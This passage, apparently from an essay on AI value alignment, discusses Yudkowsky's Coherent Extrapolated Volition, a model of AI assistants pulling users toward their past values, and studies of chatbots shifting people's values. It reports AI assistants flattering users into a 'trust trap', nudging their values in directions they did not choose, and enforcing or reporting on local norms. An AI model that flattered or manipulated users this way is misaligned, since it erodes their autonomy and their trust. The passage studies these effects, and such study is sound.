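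Even a short search for agreement carries a risk, because some settings produce agreement by themselves. If an AI could keep raising people's tendency to conform, it would always reach a point where their wishes cohered. Yudkowsky proposes trying only a few variations and having a person, whom he calls the Last Judge, review the outcome and either approve or stop it.

Two days after writing the rules about "do" and "don't", Yudkowsky decided that these safeguards might not belong in the AI's starting instructions. He worried that if every change needed broad agreement, people could hardly ever replace the programmers' first definition of volition with a better one. He considered letting a sufficiently strong majority rewrite the procedure completely. The extra weight for "don't" might then fail to protect a minority when it most needed it.

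Yudkowsky recognized that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent group, it might vote to exclude the other 20%. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the AI's starting instructions, because he thought programmers who did so would be imposing their own values on everyone. His proposal let the programmers switch the AI off before its final start, but not steer it.

### How much would be left to act on

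Even if idealization has no privileged endpoint, CEV could still be useful, because people with different ultimate aims can fear the same disasters. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should provide "emergency first aid" instead of making humanity's decisions. It would not need to know anyone's exact wishes to do that. He suggests it might be enough for the AI to be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to a measure.

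Leibo and colleagues doubt that even the simplest goals stay simple once people have to act on them. Nearly everyone can support preventing human extinction in the abstract. But people planning to prevent it must decide which sacrifices are acceptable and which parts of human life are essential, and people in many cultures put sacred values above survival. Idealized people might therefore agree that extinction should be prevented but veto one another's plans for preventing it.

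The designers could run several versions of the extrapolation and have the AI act only on what cohered in all of them. The result would depend less on the designers' own choices, but the AI would have less to do.

CEV would have the most agreement to act on if cultural evolution leads to cooperative and impartial norms. Idealized people would then agree on rules against killing and cheating, and perhaps also on what to do about a dam that would harm people downstream. The danger is that they might agree on cooperation but not on impartiality. Yudkowsky would extrapolate the people who are alive when the AI starts, and let them decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. If they cared only about those who could help or harm them, beings outside the original group would have no veto. The people downstream would be better off than those beings, because the procedure would count their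 wishes.

The third position, that there are shared limits and several acceptable moralities, suits the safeguards best. In the example where six of the ten rules are necessary for living together, the AI could act on those six and leave the other four open. But leaving a question open also affects the outcome. When people disagree about something that is already happening, waiting favours whoever benefits from it. If custom gives owners a larger share than crews, the owners keep taking it while the two sides disagree. In the dam example, the villagers may build the dam if the AI leaves the decision to them, but they can't if it obeys the "don't" from downstream.

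### Assistants that remember old values

Leaving options open is useful only if people can still change their minds. Nobody has built CEV, and the AI assistants people use learn from what their users have already said and done. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) ask how such assistants might affect values over time in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Osindero is also one of Leibo's co-authors, so the two papers are not independent.

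Each person in their model has values V and an assistant with a record M of those values. Circumstances also have an optimum E, the values that would benefit the person most at the time. A value can be a single number, such as the share of the catch that should go to the crew. At each step the record moves towards the user's present values:

M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

The user's values move towards the record, because people are influenced by an assistant they trust, and also towards the optimum, because they learn from experience:

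V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t))

Here λ is how fast the assistant updates its record, α is how strongly it pulls the user, and w is how fast the user learns. The full model adds small random changes and a pull towards the average values of the user's social contacts.

Suppose the optimum moves by v = 0.01 at each step, perhaps because the fish are moving into deeper water and boats need more crew. Let w = 0.1 and λ = 0.05. A user without an assistant keeps pace with the optimum when he is 0.1 behind it, because learning then moves him 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per step.

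Now give him an assistant with α = 0.2. Its record must also move by 0.01 a step, so it settles 0.2 behind him, since 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. From there it pulls him back by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 a step. Learning has to make up for that and still supply the 0.01 he needs to keep pace, a total of 0.05, so he ends up 0.5 behind the optimum. The general formula is

lag = v(1 + α/λ)/w

Tomašev and colleagues derive the same quantity as v(α + λ)/(λw). They also show that, under steady drift, the combined loss to a user and assistant grows with every increase in α, so any fixed amount of pull adds to that loss.

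The user may not notice, because the record is v/λ, or 0.2, behind him however strong the pull is. In the model, people judge an assistant by how well it reflects their values, and use it with probability exp(−5 × 0.2²), or about 82%. This probability is the same at α = 0 and at α = 0.2, although the user's lag is five times as large in the second case. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. Flattery makes it worse, because a flattering assistant seems to understand its user better than it does.

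The lag grows if the assistant also selects what its user learns about the world. In this example, it rises from 0.5 to 1.2 if half of what the user takes for experience comes from the assistant's record.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 users with assistants over 10,000 steps. Each user had 60 values, some that mattered throughout society and some only within a local group. After a sudden change in the optimum, users with stronger assistants took longer to recover. Recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1, that is, when the assistant pulled hard towards an old record.

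Under the two rules and the figures above, a user without an assistant takes 22 steps to close nine-tenths of the gap after a single sudden change, while a user with the assistant takes 133.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that their basic system always settles down. When the optimum drifts steadily, the user's values change at the same rate but lag behind it. The value lock-in they describe is therefore mostly a delay, which is weaker than lock-in in the usual sense, where values stop changing.

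The result is closer to real lock-in when the optimum itself depends on people's values, as it does when a parliament changes the law only after opinion has changed. If institutions move towards average opinion at a rate of 0.1 and the other figures stay the same, the optimum moves at half its original speed without assistants and at one-sixth of that original speed with them. People and institutions each wait for the other to change, which Tomašev and colleagues call *double stagnation*.

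### What works and what is right

One remedy is for the assistant to update its record faster. Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.2 cuts the lag from 0.5 to 0.2. Another remedy is to weaken the pull whenever the user is far from the optimum, but the assistant would then have to know where the optimum is. Tomašev and colleagues admit that in practice it would need a substitute measure. Whoever chose that measure would be deciding which way people's values ought to move, so the dispute about a privileged endpoint would return in a different form.

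The optimum in the model is whatever brings the most benefit under present conditions, which may not be morally right. An assistant that kept Morris's early farmers as hostile to chiefs as their grandparents were would count as harmful in this model, because it would have slowed their adaptation. If advanced AI made human labour worthless and liberal values no longer brought the most benefit, the optimum might move away from those values too. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, and give the erosion of human rights as an example of a harmful change that attachment to past values might resist.

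The model shows only what follows from its assumptions, and nobody has measured α for a real assistant. It treats every change in values as a simple pull, whereas people sometimes react against what others tell them. It also assumes that everyone has an assistant and that all assistants work alike. Nobody in the model is born or dies, which is a serious omission if Inglehart is right that values change mainly as new generations replace old ones. A child who grows up with an assistant has no long record for it to pull her back to, but she may be more easily influenced.

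These assistants give weight only to their users' pasts, whereas CEV would be based on what people would come to want. Yudkowsky hopes that it would recognize a present practice that later generations will regard as people now regard slavery, and end it sooner. He also hopes that people will eventually become wise enough to vote directly on such matters. But a forecast can go out of date. If an AI extrapolated people's wishes once and kept acting on the result, their descendants would be living by a prediction based on their ancestors' wishes.

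### Agreement that comes from the machines

Assistants could also make people's values more alike, which matters because CEV acts where people agree. Developers train many AI systems on a written set of principles, sometimes called a constitution. When Tomašev and colleagues add a constitution to their model, each assistant's record moves partly towards it and partly towards the user.

Suppose two villages never meet, their optima are +1 and −1, and the constitution is at 0. Let α be 0.2 and w be 0.1, and let the assistant move towards the user and towards the constitution at a rate of 0.05 each. The constitution then pulls each user with a strength of 0.2 × 0.05/(0.05 + 0.05) = 0.1, as strongly as experience pulls them towards their village's optimum. The villages settle at +0.5 and −0.5, half as far apart as they would be without the constitution's pull, although neither has learned anything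 from the other.

If earlier AI systems had made people's values more alike, an AI that later extrapolated their wishes would find more agreement. Anyone running coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would therefore need to know how much of that agreement came from those systems, and whether people would want to keep it if they knew its source.

In another extension of the model, assistants learn from text that other assistants produce, as some AI systems already do. If the assistants learn much faster from one another than from their users, the assistants of two people who have never met become more like each other than like the people they serve.

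Language models can develop their own conventions. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired language-model agents and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. No agent could see the whole population, yet the population settled on one name. Some names won more often than others even when single agents showed no preference, so testing each agent alone would have missed the bias. A committed minority could also overturn an established name.

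As in the fishing villages, there were multiple equilibria, since any name would have worked once most agents used it. Names are much simpler than values, and the experimenters rewarded matching, but the result still counts against assuming that AIs that each behave well alone will have acceptable norms as a group. Even if Sekatskaya is right that social beings of any kind need some rules of cooperation, the AIs' norms would not have to protect humans.

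### Whether AI use is making people's values more alike

The worry is called *value homogenization*, which *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) explains as the risk that language models reinforce dominant values and push others aside. The models seem to offer a narrower range of values than people hold. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study of 15,000 people in five countries whose preferences varied much more than the language models' responses. But the evidence on whether using the models narrows people's own values is limited.

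In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) ran an experiment with 200 American adults. In each of three rounds, participants read a different real person's dilemma, wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. In the second round, some talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The rest read a fixed text that combined points from the same three systems.

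Compared with the fixed text, the conversations moved people's priorities towards personal interests and away from their relations with others by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. Most of the change was in the values psychologists call self-enhancement. All three chatbots moved people in nearly the same direction. By the third round, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

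Rahman and colleagues found no sign that the participants' values or advice had become more alike. People can all shift in the same direction without becoming more similar. If Ann scores 2 and Ben scores 4 on some value, and both go up by 0.4, they are as far apart as before. But the average has moved in a direction that none of the participants chose, and a measure of diversity alone would not detect this. The experiment can't show what happens over years of use, or whether people from different societies would move in the same direction, since all the participants were American.

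Chatbots can have longer-lasting effects when they try to persuade. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which chatbots shifted people's moral judgments in a particular direction, and the shift lasted 14 days. Such influence would make people more alike if everyone used chatbots with the same aim, but it could drive them apart if each party or church had its own chatbot.

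There is better evidence of growing similarity in writing. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who write with language models tend to write in more similar styles, even when they use models from different companies. Two people can express opposite values in the same style, so this doesn't show that they agree. An AI that learned people's values from their writing might mistake a shared style for a shared opinion.

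### Managing disagreement instead

Leibo and colleagues, who reject the idea that reflection leads everyone to one answer, would have AI help people live together while they disagree. They propose four design principles:

1. *Contextual grounding.* An AI should know enough about the situation to judge what is appropriate, such as where it is, who is present and what roles they have. A joke that suits a comedy writer's assistant would be out of place in a company's technical support.
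2. *Community customization.* Communities should be able to shape the norms of the AI systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets.
3. *Continual adaptation.* An AI should keep learning what is appropriate from people's approval and disapproval, instead of stopping when its training ends.
4. *Polycentric governance.* Many overlapping authorities should share decisions about how AI behaves, including users, app developers, platforms and regulators.

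The first two would let each fishing village have an assistant that understood the village's rules about shares. The third corresponds to a high λ in the model of Tomašev and colleagues, so it should reduce the lag. The fourth guards against a single constitution pulling everyone towards one point.

An assistant that learns from approval and disapproval can learn useless rules, because people can punish breaches of those too. It would learn the rule about throwing fish back into the lake as faithfully as a ban on theft. If it then reminded people of the rule or reported those who broke it, it could prolong a custom that villagers might otherwise have dropped.

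The more basic objection is that managing conflict also requires shared standards. When a village builds a dam, someone has to decide whether the people downstream are a party to the dispute. A procedure for compromise can't settle this, because the parties have to be chosen before it can begin. Customizing an assistant to a community's norms raises the same problem inside the community, where those who shape the assistant's norms may be the ones who benefit from them. An assistant that followed the local norms of a segregated town in the American South in 1950 would have helped enforce segregation.

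Leibo and colleagues accept part of this, saying that peaceful coexistence often relies on widely held procedural norms and on the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. They also want the company that provides a basic AI model to keep "fundamental safety guardrails" while others adapt the model to local use. In their view, these standards are products of history that people defend for practical reasons, so nobody has to find a timeless foundation for them.

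They add that people who disagree may still obey a ruling they think legitimate, follow a law out of self-interest or habit, or give way to force. One of their examples of force is the American government's enforcement of school desegregation after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954. The example shows that order doesn't require everyone's consent, but local officials who defended segregation could have argued that they were keeping the peace too. To say that the government was right to overrule them, one needs a standard for whose interests count, which their aim of avoiding conflict doesn't provide.

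This reply doesn't bring back the need for complete agreement. A rule that everyone affected has a voice is much easier to agree on than a full morality, and people can accept it for different reasons. Yudkowsky's picture of a good result is also modest. He imagines CEV choosing a small set of background rules that people can understand and leaving the details of their lives to them. Both proposals therefore need a short list of common rules that leaves room for variety. Leibo and colleagues would have existing institutions argue over that list and revise it, while Yudkowsky would derive it from what people would want after reflection. Institutions give the most say to those who already have power. Extrapolation could in principle give everyone an equal say, but people would have to trust a calculation they couldn't check themselves.
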